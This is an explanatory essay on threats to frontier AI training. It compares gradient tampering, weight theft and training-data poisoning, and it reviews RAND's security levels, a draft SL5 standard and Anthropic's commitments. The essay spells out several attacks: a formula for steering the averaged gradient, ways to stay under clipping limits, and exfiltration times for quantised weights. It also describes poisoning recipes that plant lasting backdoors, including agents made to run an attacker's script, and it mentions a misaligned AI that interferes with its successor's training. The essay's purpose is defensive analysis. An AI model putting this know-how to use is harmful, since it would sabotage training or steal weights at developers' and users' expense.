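# How gradient tampering ranks among the security threats to frontier AI training

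## What an intruder inside a training cluster can do

In gradient tampering, an attacker who controls one of the machines training an AI model sends false numbers to the others, which use them to update the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists mostly of weights, many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, this is far too much work for one machine, so developers divide it among thousands of servers. Each server normally uses what the others send without checking it.

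An intruder inside a training cluster could tamper with gradients, but they could also copy the model's weights, plant harmful examples in the training data, or overwrite a saved version of the model. How much attention developers should give gradient tampering depends on how it compares with these other attacks.

### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every machine loads a batch of data, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides the rest into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. The forward pass runs the data through the model to get its outputs. The backward pass uses the error in those outputs to compute the gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives how steeply the error on this batch would rise if that weight increased. The optimisation step then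 moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the error.

To speed up training, a developer runs several full copies of this computation, called workers, in parallel on different data. The workers average their gradients, and each applies the same average, so the copies of the model stay identical. Hugging Face gives 4 to 60 million tokens (fragments of words) per step as the typical batch size for recent language models.

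*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Meta built to train its Llama 4 models on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. In that system, a worker is a group of about 4,000 GPUs, and the workers average their gradients at the end of each step. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 25 workers. With eight GPUs to a server, each worker spans about 500 servers, or training nodes, so an intruder who takes over one node controls about one five-hundredth of one worker.

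The machines in a cluster like this average their gradients by passing them around a ring, without a central machine. One machine sends its gradients to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes on the running total, and so on around the ring. Meta's system also has a coordinator that watches for faults. When a machine breaks down, the coordinator drops that machine's group and the remaining groups carry on. This doesn't protect against a machine that stays on schedule but sends wrong gradients.

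### How nodes divide one worker's job

The damage an intruder can do by controlling one five-hundredth of a worker depends on how the developer has split the model. Large runs combine several common ways of splitting it.

A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the output of the layer below as input. In *pipeline parallelism*, each node holds a few consecutive layers. It receives intermediate results from the node before it, runs its own layers, and sends the results on. Gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. A false intermediate result corrupts everything that later nodes compute from it, including the error at the end of the pipeline, so the gradients sent back to earlier layers are wrong too. A node with a few layers can therefore corrupt the gradient of a whole worker.

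In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue that the next node could not detect the tampering, because each node receives numbers only from its predecessor and has nothing to compare them with. If a node sends only zeros, for example, the next node cannot tell whether that is tampering, and passes on whatever it computes from them. The paper covers contributors who pool their computers to train one model, usually in a single pipeline. A company with 25 workers has at least 25 pipelines, whose results it could compare. But those pipelines run on different text, and Lu and colleagues note that intermediate results vary with the data more than gradients do, which limits how much the comparison would help.

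*Tensor parallelism* splits individual layers across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying its input by a large table of weights. Each chip can hold a slice of the table and multiply the input by it, and the chips then join or add up their partial results. They have to do this in every layer, so developers mostly keep the split inside one node. Hugging Face measured a marked drop in speed when the split went beyond eight GPUs, though Si and colleagues describe a way to hide much of the delay when it spans two nodes. If a layer spans nodes, a single false partial result is enough to change the layer's output.

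The remaining method is fully sharded data parallelism, in which each node stores only a slice of the weights. Just before computing a layer, a node collects the missing slices from the other nodes, and it deletes them after use. If a developer uses this method alone, the whole model passes through every node in every step, so an intruder on a single node could copy all the weights.

It also matters for tampering, because the optimisation step is usually divided the same way. Each machine updates only its own slice of the weights, then sends the new values to the rest. An intruder can falsify those values without falsifying any gradient, so a defence that inspects only the gradients would miss the change. The change still violates gradient integrity, the property that the updates applied to a model came from a correct computation on the intended data and code.

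### How one worker can dictate the average

Write g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the gradients of n workers. The cluster computes

g = (1/n) Σ gᵢ

and then moves the weights a small distance against g. Now suppose that an intruder controls worker n, knows the other gradients, and would like the average to be some vector u of their own choosing. The intruder sends the first line below, and the second line follows:

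gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

g = (1/n) (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁ + n·u − g₁ − … − gₙ₋₁) = u

This is the full proof from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on "Byzantine" workers, which may send anything at all, through fault or malice. It holds for any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight, so reducing a suspect worker's weight does not help. The developer would have to set that weight to zero, which requires already knowing which worker to exclude.

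The assumption that the intruder knows the other gradients is a strong one, and it is fair to ask how much of the result survives without it. Most of it does. An intruder who knows nothing about the other workers can compute an honest gradient, add n·d to it, and send that. The average then shifts by exactly d. What the intruder loses is the power to cancel the honest workers' contribution. In a ring even that power partly returns, since the last machine to add its share to a running total has just received the sum of all the others. (Different stretches of the gradient have different last machines, so one position gives this view of only part of it.)

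The ring is also more vulnerable than the 2017 model, in which Blanchard and colleagues assumed that a reliable central server adds the gradients. In the ring, the workers do the adding, so an intruder can leave their own gradient unaltered and falsify the total. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate attack that needs a separate check.

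An intruder who only wants to make the model worse can choose almost any u. To give the model a hidden behaviour, the natural choice is the gradient computed on examples of that behaviour. This is very close to data poisoning, which means planting harmful training examples. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes both as manipulation of the model update, with a tampering worker sending the malicious gradient itself and poisoned data causing honest workers to compute one. Tampering gives the intruder finer control at each step. But the two-line proof covers only a single step and does not show that anyone could steer a frontier model to a chosen behaviour over a full training run.

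### What a limit on the size of the update stops

To move the average by d, an intruder who controls one of n workers must send a gradient that is off by n·d. With 25 workers, the error must be 25 times the intended effect, which makes it stand out. As a precaution against large values, training code also often "clips" the averaged gradient g before the optimisation step. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a set limit c, the code multiplies g by c/‖g‖, which shortens it to length c without changing its direction.

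Capping the gradient's length at c means that one step can move the weights by at most c times the learning rate, the factor that scales every update. Without the cap, a single enormous gradient could move the weights arbitrarily far and ruin the model in one step.

It does nothing about direction, though, and here clipping can even work in the intruder's favour. Take 25 workers and a limit of 1. Suppose that the 24 honest gradients have an average of length 1, and the intruder sends a vector of length 25,000. The combined average has a length of about 1,000, nearly all of it the intruder's. Clipping divides everything by 1,000. The update that remains has length 1 and points where the intruder chose, with the work of 24 honest workers reduced to about a thousandth of it. (Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the update again, which changes the figures but does not restore the direction.)

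Anyone who logs the gradient's length before clipping would see an attack that crude. A more patient intruder picks a vector u shorter than the clipping threshold c, so clipping never takes effect, and repeats it. Over T steps, this can move the weights up to T times the maximum step size in the chosen direction.

Limiting the length of each worker's gradient before averaging works better. If no gradient can be longer than c, replacing one of n gradients moves the average by at most 2c/n, or 8 per cent of c with 25 workers. Gorbunov and colleagues use a more refined version of this limit, but they acknowledge that attackers can get round it by spreading the damage over many steps, so they add random checks in which some workers recompute the gradients of others. Ring all-reduce also mixes the gradients before anyone sees them separately, so limiting each worker's gradient requires a different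 and usually slower way to combine them, known generally as robust aggregation.

Even a combining rule with a proof behind it may guarantee less than it seems to. The early proofs showed that training still converges, or settles down, despite a minority of malicious workers. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued that this is not enough because an attacker can still influence where training ends up. Having many weights helps the attacker because small changes to each gradient entry can add up to a large one. In a model with a trillion weights, changing every entry by one millionth adds a vector of length 1, the entire limit in the example above, although no single entry looks odd. Bareilles and colleagues also cite high dimension as a reason malicious updates are hard to identify.

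### Aims and routes

Ranking the threats depends on separating what an intruder wants from how they go about it, which the discussion so far has mixed up. Information security sorts harms by which of three properties they violate, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. *Confidentiality* means that secrets, above all the weights, stay secret. *Integrity* means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the training machinery. *Availability* means that systems run when people need them.

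An intruder who tries to steal the model attacks its confidentiality. Giving the model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, is an attack on integrity that Banerjee and Aarne call subversion. Sabotage, which makes the model worse without giving it a hidden purpose, is also an attack on integrity, but if the intruder only slows training down, it is closer to an attack on availability. The intruder may be a foreign intelligence service or an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also include a misaligned AI agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, which might interfere with the training of its own successor.

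The routes line up with these aims unevenly:

| Route | Possess the model | Give it hidden behaviour | Make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Yes | No, only in the thief's copy | No |
| Data poisoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing saved weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient tampering | No | In principle | Yes |

Developers regularly save the model's weights during training and restart from the last saved version after a fault, which happens often with 100,000 GPUs. An intruder who can write to the storage holding these versions can replace one with their own. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage to the weights is easy to catch, because the model's error jumps away from its recorded trend. They worry more about an intruder substituting a complete model trained separately. They propose signing each saved version and checking its fingerprint before use, which should slow training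 very little.

Gradient tampering and data poisoning overlap when an intruder on a training node alters a batch of text in memory just before the node computes a gradient from it. If another machine repeats the computation from the original text, the two gradients will differ and reveal the change. But this comparison will not detect harmful text that was already in the training set when the run began, because both machines will compute the same gradient from it.

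Those checks also take machines and time away from training, and they don't address the other three threats in the table. Someone who controls a node may well be able to carry out those attacks too, by reading the weights as they pass through, changing the data, or perhaps reaching the saved versions of the model. A developer therefore has to decide whether to accept slower training to prevent gradient tampering while the other attacks remain possible.

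## The case for preventing weight theft first

The main argument for preventing weight theft first is that an intruder who copies a model's weights gets the whole product of the training run, while one who tampers with gradients has only a chance of spoiling it. Much of the supporting material comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

Training a frontier model takes chips, data and know-how. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes far less. The thief needs computing time, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. They also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but they might be able to work that out from the weights. They can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. These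 prices are from 2024, but the gap is so large that the exact figures hardly matter.

Gradient tampering gives an attacker no immediate gain comparable to stolen weights. The attacker has to wait for the run to finish, hope the change survives the rest of training and the developer's tests, and then find a way to profit from a model that someone else controls.

Theft is also permanent, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights. A developer who discovers tampering halfway through a run can go back to a version saved before the tampering began, and loses only the work done since. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. But a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and going back to a saved version doesn't help against a backdoor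 (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that nobody finds until the model is in use. Permanence is therefore a reason to prevent theft first mainly when the alternative is tampering that the developer would notice.

Theft probably also attracts more kinds of attackers. Criminals can sell the weights, rival companies can study them, governments can use them, and activists can publish them. Tampering is useful only to someone who benefits when this particular developer's model goes wrong and who understands training well enough to cause that. This argument is based on motives rather than a count of attacks, and it has exceptions, such as a disgruntled employee who may well prefer sabotage.

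RAND also concentrated on weights because developers can protect them more easily than most related assets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often comes from public sources. RAND notes in a later report that algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights, however, are enormous, few people need to read them in full, and a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers. Many of the same measures help against tampering, since an intruder who never reaches a training node can neither copy weights from it nor send false gradients.

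### What one node can read

The argument so far assumes that an intruder on a training node can access the model, but whether they can depends on how the developer has split it across nodes.

A model with 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB. If the developer trains it over 500 nodes using only fully sharded data parallelism, each node stores only about 4 GB of weights. But every layer passes through each node during a training step, so an intruder on one node who saves each layer has all 2 TB after one step.

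Pipeline parallelism gives the intruder much less. With 16 equal stages, a node handles one sixteenth of the layers, which amounts to 125 GB of weights. Sharding a stage over several nodes doesn't reduce this, because each node still collects the whole stage's weights to compute it. Tensor parallelism doesn't reduce it either when the developer keeps it inside one node, as is usual, because the node's eight chips together hold every slice. If the split spans two nodes, each node holds half of the stage's weights.

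A sixteenth of the layers has much less than a sixteenth of the full model's value, because those layers cannot produce text without the other fifteen stages. They would still reveal something about the architecture. To assemble a working copy from the nodes, the intruder would have to break into at least one node in every stage, and each additional break-in would increase the chance of detection.

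### Getting the copy out

The thief must then move the data out of the developer's control. If S is the size of the copy in bytes and r is the speed of the outbound connection in bits per second, the transfer takes 8S/r seconds:

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Whole model, rounded to 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
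| One of 16 pipeline stages, 2 bytes per weight | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |

The middle row matters because a thief does not have to send the weights at full precision. People who run openly published models on small machines routinely round the weights to 4 bits and accept some loss of quality. A developer who bases a speed limit on the model's full size would therefore overestimate the time needed to steal it by a factor of four. The limit would have to be about 0.13 Mbit/s for even the rounded copy to take a year to send.

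Training changes the weights at every step, so a thief who sent them straight from memory over a slow connection for several months would end up with pieces of many different models. The thief would have to save a snapshot first, and the developer can look for half a terabyte or more of unexplained data on a training node. An unfinished model is also worth less than a finished one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes proposals to prevent weight theft by limiting outbound bandwidth. The weights run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them out over a slow connection would take a long time. The limit has to sit at the edge of the cluster, because training needs very fast links inside it. VentureBeat reports a link speed of 1.8 TB per second for each GPU in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, fast enough to transfer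 the whole 2 TB model in little more than a second.

Whether someone who has subverted a node could "more easily" steal the weights than tamper with the gradients depends on the cluster. With full sharding and a gigabit connection to the outside, theft is much easier. The intruder can copy the model in one training step and send it out in an afternoon, without understanding how training responds to false gradients. With 16 pipeline stages and a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the same intruder would spend 11.6 days sending a fragment that does not run, so theft from the node is harder to complete than gradient tampering.

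### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave developers and governments a common scale for this problem. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 came out as probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop:

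| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access control; encryption of stored weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult; close monitoring |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing |
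| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation; eight independent layers of security |

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is being used and can report what software the hardware is running. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the limits on output rate. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive in practice, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The disagreement probably stems partly from what the machines are used for. A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, at about 4 bytes a token. That is generous for a training cluster, which mostly sends out logs and test results, but a service with millions of customers would soon reach it.

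RAND restricted its analysis to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledged that integrity matters, but left data poisoning off its list of attacks because poisoning is seldom a step towards stealing a model. A few of its measures would still hinder tampering. At SL3, for instance, the developer frequently compares its machines with a known good configuration, which could expose altered training code. But the security levels measure resistance to theft, and a developer could meet every SL4 requirement without any way to detect a false gradient.

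### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level into draft requirements and widened its purpose. They wrote the standard for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It is meant to withstand a state-backed opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. They expect such an opponent to want either to acquire a rival's AI or to hold the rival back, and they name integrity and availability as security objectives alongside confidentiality.

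The design still focuses on preventing theft. Everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, goes inside a "Weight Enclave", a network in a single building with no connection to the internet. Hardware at its edge caps the rate at which data can leave, so that a thief could not extract the weights in a useful time even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the cap, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat. They note that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to cross the boundary. To keep those outputs small, they suggest stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning or combining results before they leave.

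A cap low enough to keep the weights from leaving also keeps the gradients from leaving, because a gradient has one number for every weight. A developer training one model in two buildings would normally exchange gradients between them over a fast connection. In the example above, sending one uncompressed gradient at 1 Mbit/s would take 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible, and raise the possibility of carrying gradients between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

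Several of their controls do apply to the training computation. The AI chips in an enclave may run only code that the developer has signed, which stops an intruder from loading a program that computes false gradients. The chips must authenticate one another and encrypt the links between them in a way that reveals changes, so someone who taps a cable cannot alter a gradient in transit without detection. They must also deny the host server access to their memory, so an intruder who controls only that server would struggle to read the weights or rewrite a gradient. Another proposed control would have the chips verify that operations run in an approved order. It is meant to stop thieves, but it would also restrict an intruder who tried to assemble a false gradient from authorised operations.

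None of these controls checks whether a gradient is correct. If an intruder gets past a chip's protections, the chip can send a false gradient under its own valid key, and the receiving chip confirms only that nobody changed it in transit. The draft standard doesn't require developers to repeat part of the computation on another machine, or to combine gradients by a rule that limits the effect of false ones. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and a developer could add gradient checks in software much later, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they were judged not worth having.

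Some of the chip protections are not yet available either. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's processor for part of their isolation, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products withstand physical attack. Until better chips arrive, an intruder with enough control over a node may be able to read weights and falsify gradients, both of which the enclave design should prevent. The cap on outbound traffic would then stop the theft of weights but not the tampering with gradients.

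The standard requires developers to hold outside training data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but acknowledges that current screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Developers' own commitments also addressed theft first. Around 2023, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that it offered outsiders its most capable models only through an online interface, which kept the weights and source code under its control. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced protections it calls ASL-3. It described the security half as protecting weights from non-state attackers, with limits on outbound bandwidth and two-person approval for certain actions. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) explained that the bandwidth limits are meant to stop anyone from taking the entire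 set of weights.

Anthropic's current goals are broader. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) says its security work aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By July 2027 it wants to have made most of a long list of improvements to protect its weights, training and other internal systems. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. One stated purpose is to make sure that no insider, outside attacker or AI model has manipulated training.

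These are targets rather than existing defences, and they don't specify a method. Records of who changed which code or data would help catch an employee who edits a training script. They would be much less useful against someone who alters numbers in a node's memory, because that leaves no entry in the log unless the node also records and compares what it computes. The public roadmap includes no check on gradients, though Anthropic has removed some details from it for security reasons.

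Anthropic's most concrete integrity work deals with finished models. *Previous goals* (2026) describes the fear that very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own ends. Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. The prototype would expose someone who swapped the weights after training, but not gradient tampering, because the outputs of a model corrupted during training still match its weights.

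The company has also changed its position on isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had tested prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon, though only to produce outputs, not to train them.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, classes both the theft of a model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification as critical safety incidents. This shared classification doesn't guarantee equal protection, because a developer can report only the incidents it detects, and a false gradient that nobody checks will go unreported.

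### When theft is the harder attack

The main problem with putting theft first is that the argument for it weakens as developers act on it. Once they tightly cap outbound data, a thief on a training node needs weeks or months to send the weights out through a connection the developer is monitoring. The cap doesn't stop gradient tampering, because false gradients travel over the fast internal links that training requires, mixed in with thousands of genuine ones. The intruder still needs a way in, and might find updates on the run useful, but can write the whole plan into malicious code beforehand and needs no further contact with it.

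Sabotage of this kind has worked against isolated systems before. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, and RAND cites reports that it got in through the plant's suppliers. Blocking the routes by which weights could be stolen therefore does not necessarily keep saboteurs out. Stuxnet is weaker evidence of what a tamperer could achieve, because wrecking a centrifuge is a simpler goal than giving a language model a chosen behaviour.

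Tight caps are part of RAND's SL4 and above, and a developer at that level has already shut out most of the criminals, opportunists and disgruntled employees who made theft look more common than tampering. The remaining attackers are mostly states, which are the most likely to have both the skill to tamper with training and a reason to do it.

Defenders of putting theft first can answer that weights can be stolen from places other than training nodes. RAND warns that less secure copies of the weights defeat good security elsewhere. The servers that answer customers hold complete copies and need far more outbound capacity than a training cluster. Someone with authorised access might also carry the weights out on a drive, and a rival can train an imitation on the model's outputs, which no cap sized to the weights will prevent. These risks justify continued spending on theft prevention across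 the company, but an intruder on a training node behind a tight cap would still find tampering easier to attempt than theft, though not necessarily easier to succeed at.

It still makes sense for a developer to start by preventing weight theft. A cap on outbound traffic adds little or no training time, because it doesn't slow the links inside a single-site cluster. Without a cap, an intruder on a fully sharded node can copy the whole model within hours and has no need to tamper with gradients.

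## The case for securing training data first

The main reason to secure training data before gradients is that an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without breaking into the cluster. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where anyone can add to it, and a cap on outbound traffic does not stop poisoned text from coming in. Another reason is that checks on gradients do not detect this attack, because a machine that trains on poisoned text computes its gradient correctly.

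### Why poisoning ranks first

Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning at the top of their list of ways to compromise a model, and they distinguish two stages at which it can happen. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from trillions of tokens of mostly public text. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples to turn the model into a useful assistant.

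Poisoning pre-training data requires no access to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it and afterwards let users bypass its safety limits. They think even terrorist groups with modest skills might try to poison public datasets. But outsiders can't tell whether their text will survive the developer's filters or affect the model as they hope. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write text that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet this data less carefully.

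Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to notice them, but their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. They don't discuss gradient tampering, and their argument does not extend well to a careful version of it. An intruder who nudges every update slightly towards a chosen backdoor leaves no suspicious zeros in the weights. The error on ordinary text need not rise either, because the backdoor only changes the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. In the poisoning experiments described below, backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor made with false gradients would show up more clearly.

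Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. This is hard to reconcile with their ranking, which is based on ease of detection. The better argument for the ranking is that tampering with gradients requires more access. An attacker has to control a training node, probably for many steps, whereas someone poisoning the training data may need only a website.

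### What 250 documents can do

Until recently, researchers assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that would mean writing billions of poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

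The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

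The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Souly and colleagues then continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, to test a different backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. The same was broadly true when they fine-tuned an existing chatbot to answer harmful requests after a trigger, with anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

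If this pattern holds for frontier models, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents. But a model with a trillion weights is nearly 80 times larger than the largest one in the study, and nobody can tell from these results what would happen at that size.

The backdoors were also very simple. Producing gibberish is much easier than writing subtly insecure code for one customer. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and brief training on examples that taught Pythia to answer German questions in English almost removed it. Souly and colleagues showed that a small amount of poisoned data can backdoor a model, but not that the backdoor would survive everything a developer does before release.

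### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

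They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on a target's own machine. For each test prompt they ran the agent 32 times, and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once:

| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
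|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, and post-training did little to help. After pre-training, the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general tests. The poison was ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change mentioning that a certain path should set off the command. This worked much better than imitation conversations in which the agent obeyed the trigger. Those conversations reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model with the file-path trigger.

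Hu and colleagues used far more than 250 documents, about 500,000 at the 0.1 per cent dose. When they cut that to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, down from 20 per cent for a comparable run at the full dose. They trained only one model at each of the lower doses, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, 250 documents can't be assumed to suffice for every backdoor. A harmful behaviour that lasts through post-training may require many more, and these models were smaller than those in the earlier study.

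Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that poison need not contain the behaviour it teaches. They wanted a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. To do this they computed the gradient that would teach the secret directly, and searched for other text that would produce a similar one. If s is the gradient for the secret and p the gradient for the candidate text, they looked for text that maximises

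cos(s, p) = (s · p) / (‖s‖ ‖p‖)

which is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Poison amounting to less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens was enough to leave a detectable trace of the secret.

The attacker in effect chooses a false gradient to send and gets an honest machine to compute something close to it. The method is demanding because the attacker has to train their own model and know which tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer uses. The experiments only went up to models with 1.4 billion weights. The resulting text was close to nonsense, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method for a benign use, letting the owner of a dataset find out whether someone had trained on it.

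### How much of one worker's data this would take

An intruder inside the cluster can also poison data by changing the text that a worker reads. Suppose 128 workers share a batch of 16 million tokens, so each reads 125,000 tokens per step. Banerjee and Aarne take a poisoned document to be 1,150 tokens long, so 250 documents come to 287,500 tokens, or 2.3 steps of one worker's data. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which makes 420,000 tokens, or 3.4 steps. A run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 940,000 steps at this batch size, so either amount is a tiny fraction of what the worker reads over the run.

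This measures only quantity, and an intruder who poisoned three or four steps in a row might well fail. Souly and colleagues scattered their 250 documents through the whole run. They suspect that a model needs several separate updates on poisoned text to learn a backdoor, because putting more poison in each batch raised the number of examples required. When they trained Pythia only on poisoned text, it learned the German backdoor after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, and clean training afterwards gradually weakened the backdoor. The learning rate also matters. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker needed more poison when the rate was lower, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. An intruder would probably do better to insert one document at a time over several weeks, which would require keeping control of the node for that long.

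An intruder's options also depend on which node they control. In a pipeline, the first stage reads the text and the last stage needs it to score the model's predictions. The nodes in between handle only intermediate results, so an intruder there has no text to alter and would have to falsify those results instead. Even a first-stage node may see only part of its worker's text. If six nodes share that stage and each reads different documents, one node handles about 21,000 tokens per step and would need 20 steps to take in 420,000 tokens of poison. The extra steps are hardly an obstacle, since spreading the poison out seems to help. A bigger obstacle is that changing the text in the first stage achieves little if the last stage scores the predictions against the original, so the intruder may have to alter both copies.

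### Why checks on gradients miss poisoned text

Now suppose the 250 poisoned documents were already in the dataset when training began. Over 940,000 steps, one comes up about every 3,750 steps. It makes up 1.3 per cent of the text one worker processes in that step and 0.01 per cent of the whole batch. The worker computes the correct gradient for the text it received and sends it on.

Defenses against gradient tampering offer little protection against poisoned training data, because the workers correctly compute the gradients the attacker wanted. Repeating the computation on another machine gives the same answer. Hardware that reports what software a node is running will accurately confirm that it is running the right program. Limiting the influence of unusual workers does little, because the poisoned documents are scattered among all the workers and none looks unusual for long.

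Bareilles and colleagues argue, however, that better rules for combining gradients should be useful even when a single machine does all the training, because false gradients and poisoned data have similar effects. For that to help here, the developer would have to apply the rule to individual documents, or small groups of them, instead of whole workers. That would add a lot of work and would probably also suppress what the model learns from honest documents on rare subjects, since their gradients look unusual too.

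### Whether false gradients can do more than poisoned data

An intruder who can send false gradients is at least as powerful as one who can only change a worker's data, because the first intruder can always compute a gradient on poisoned text and send that. Theorists have given answers that seem to conflict on whether the first intruder is more powerful.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can turn any false-gradient attack into data poisoning. The proof covers personalised federated learning, in which participants train together without sharing their data and each gets their own version of the model. It also assumes that the system is "probably approximately correct", which roughly means that a participant who supplies enough honest data will very likely get a model close to the right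 one for them.

The proof depends heavily on that assumption. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes the proof, in which the attacker starts with the model they want, generates random inputs, and labels each one as that model would. A system that learns reliably from its data will then learn the model the attacker chose. The survey reports successful attacks of this kind on linear regression and classification, which are much simpler than training a language model.

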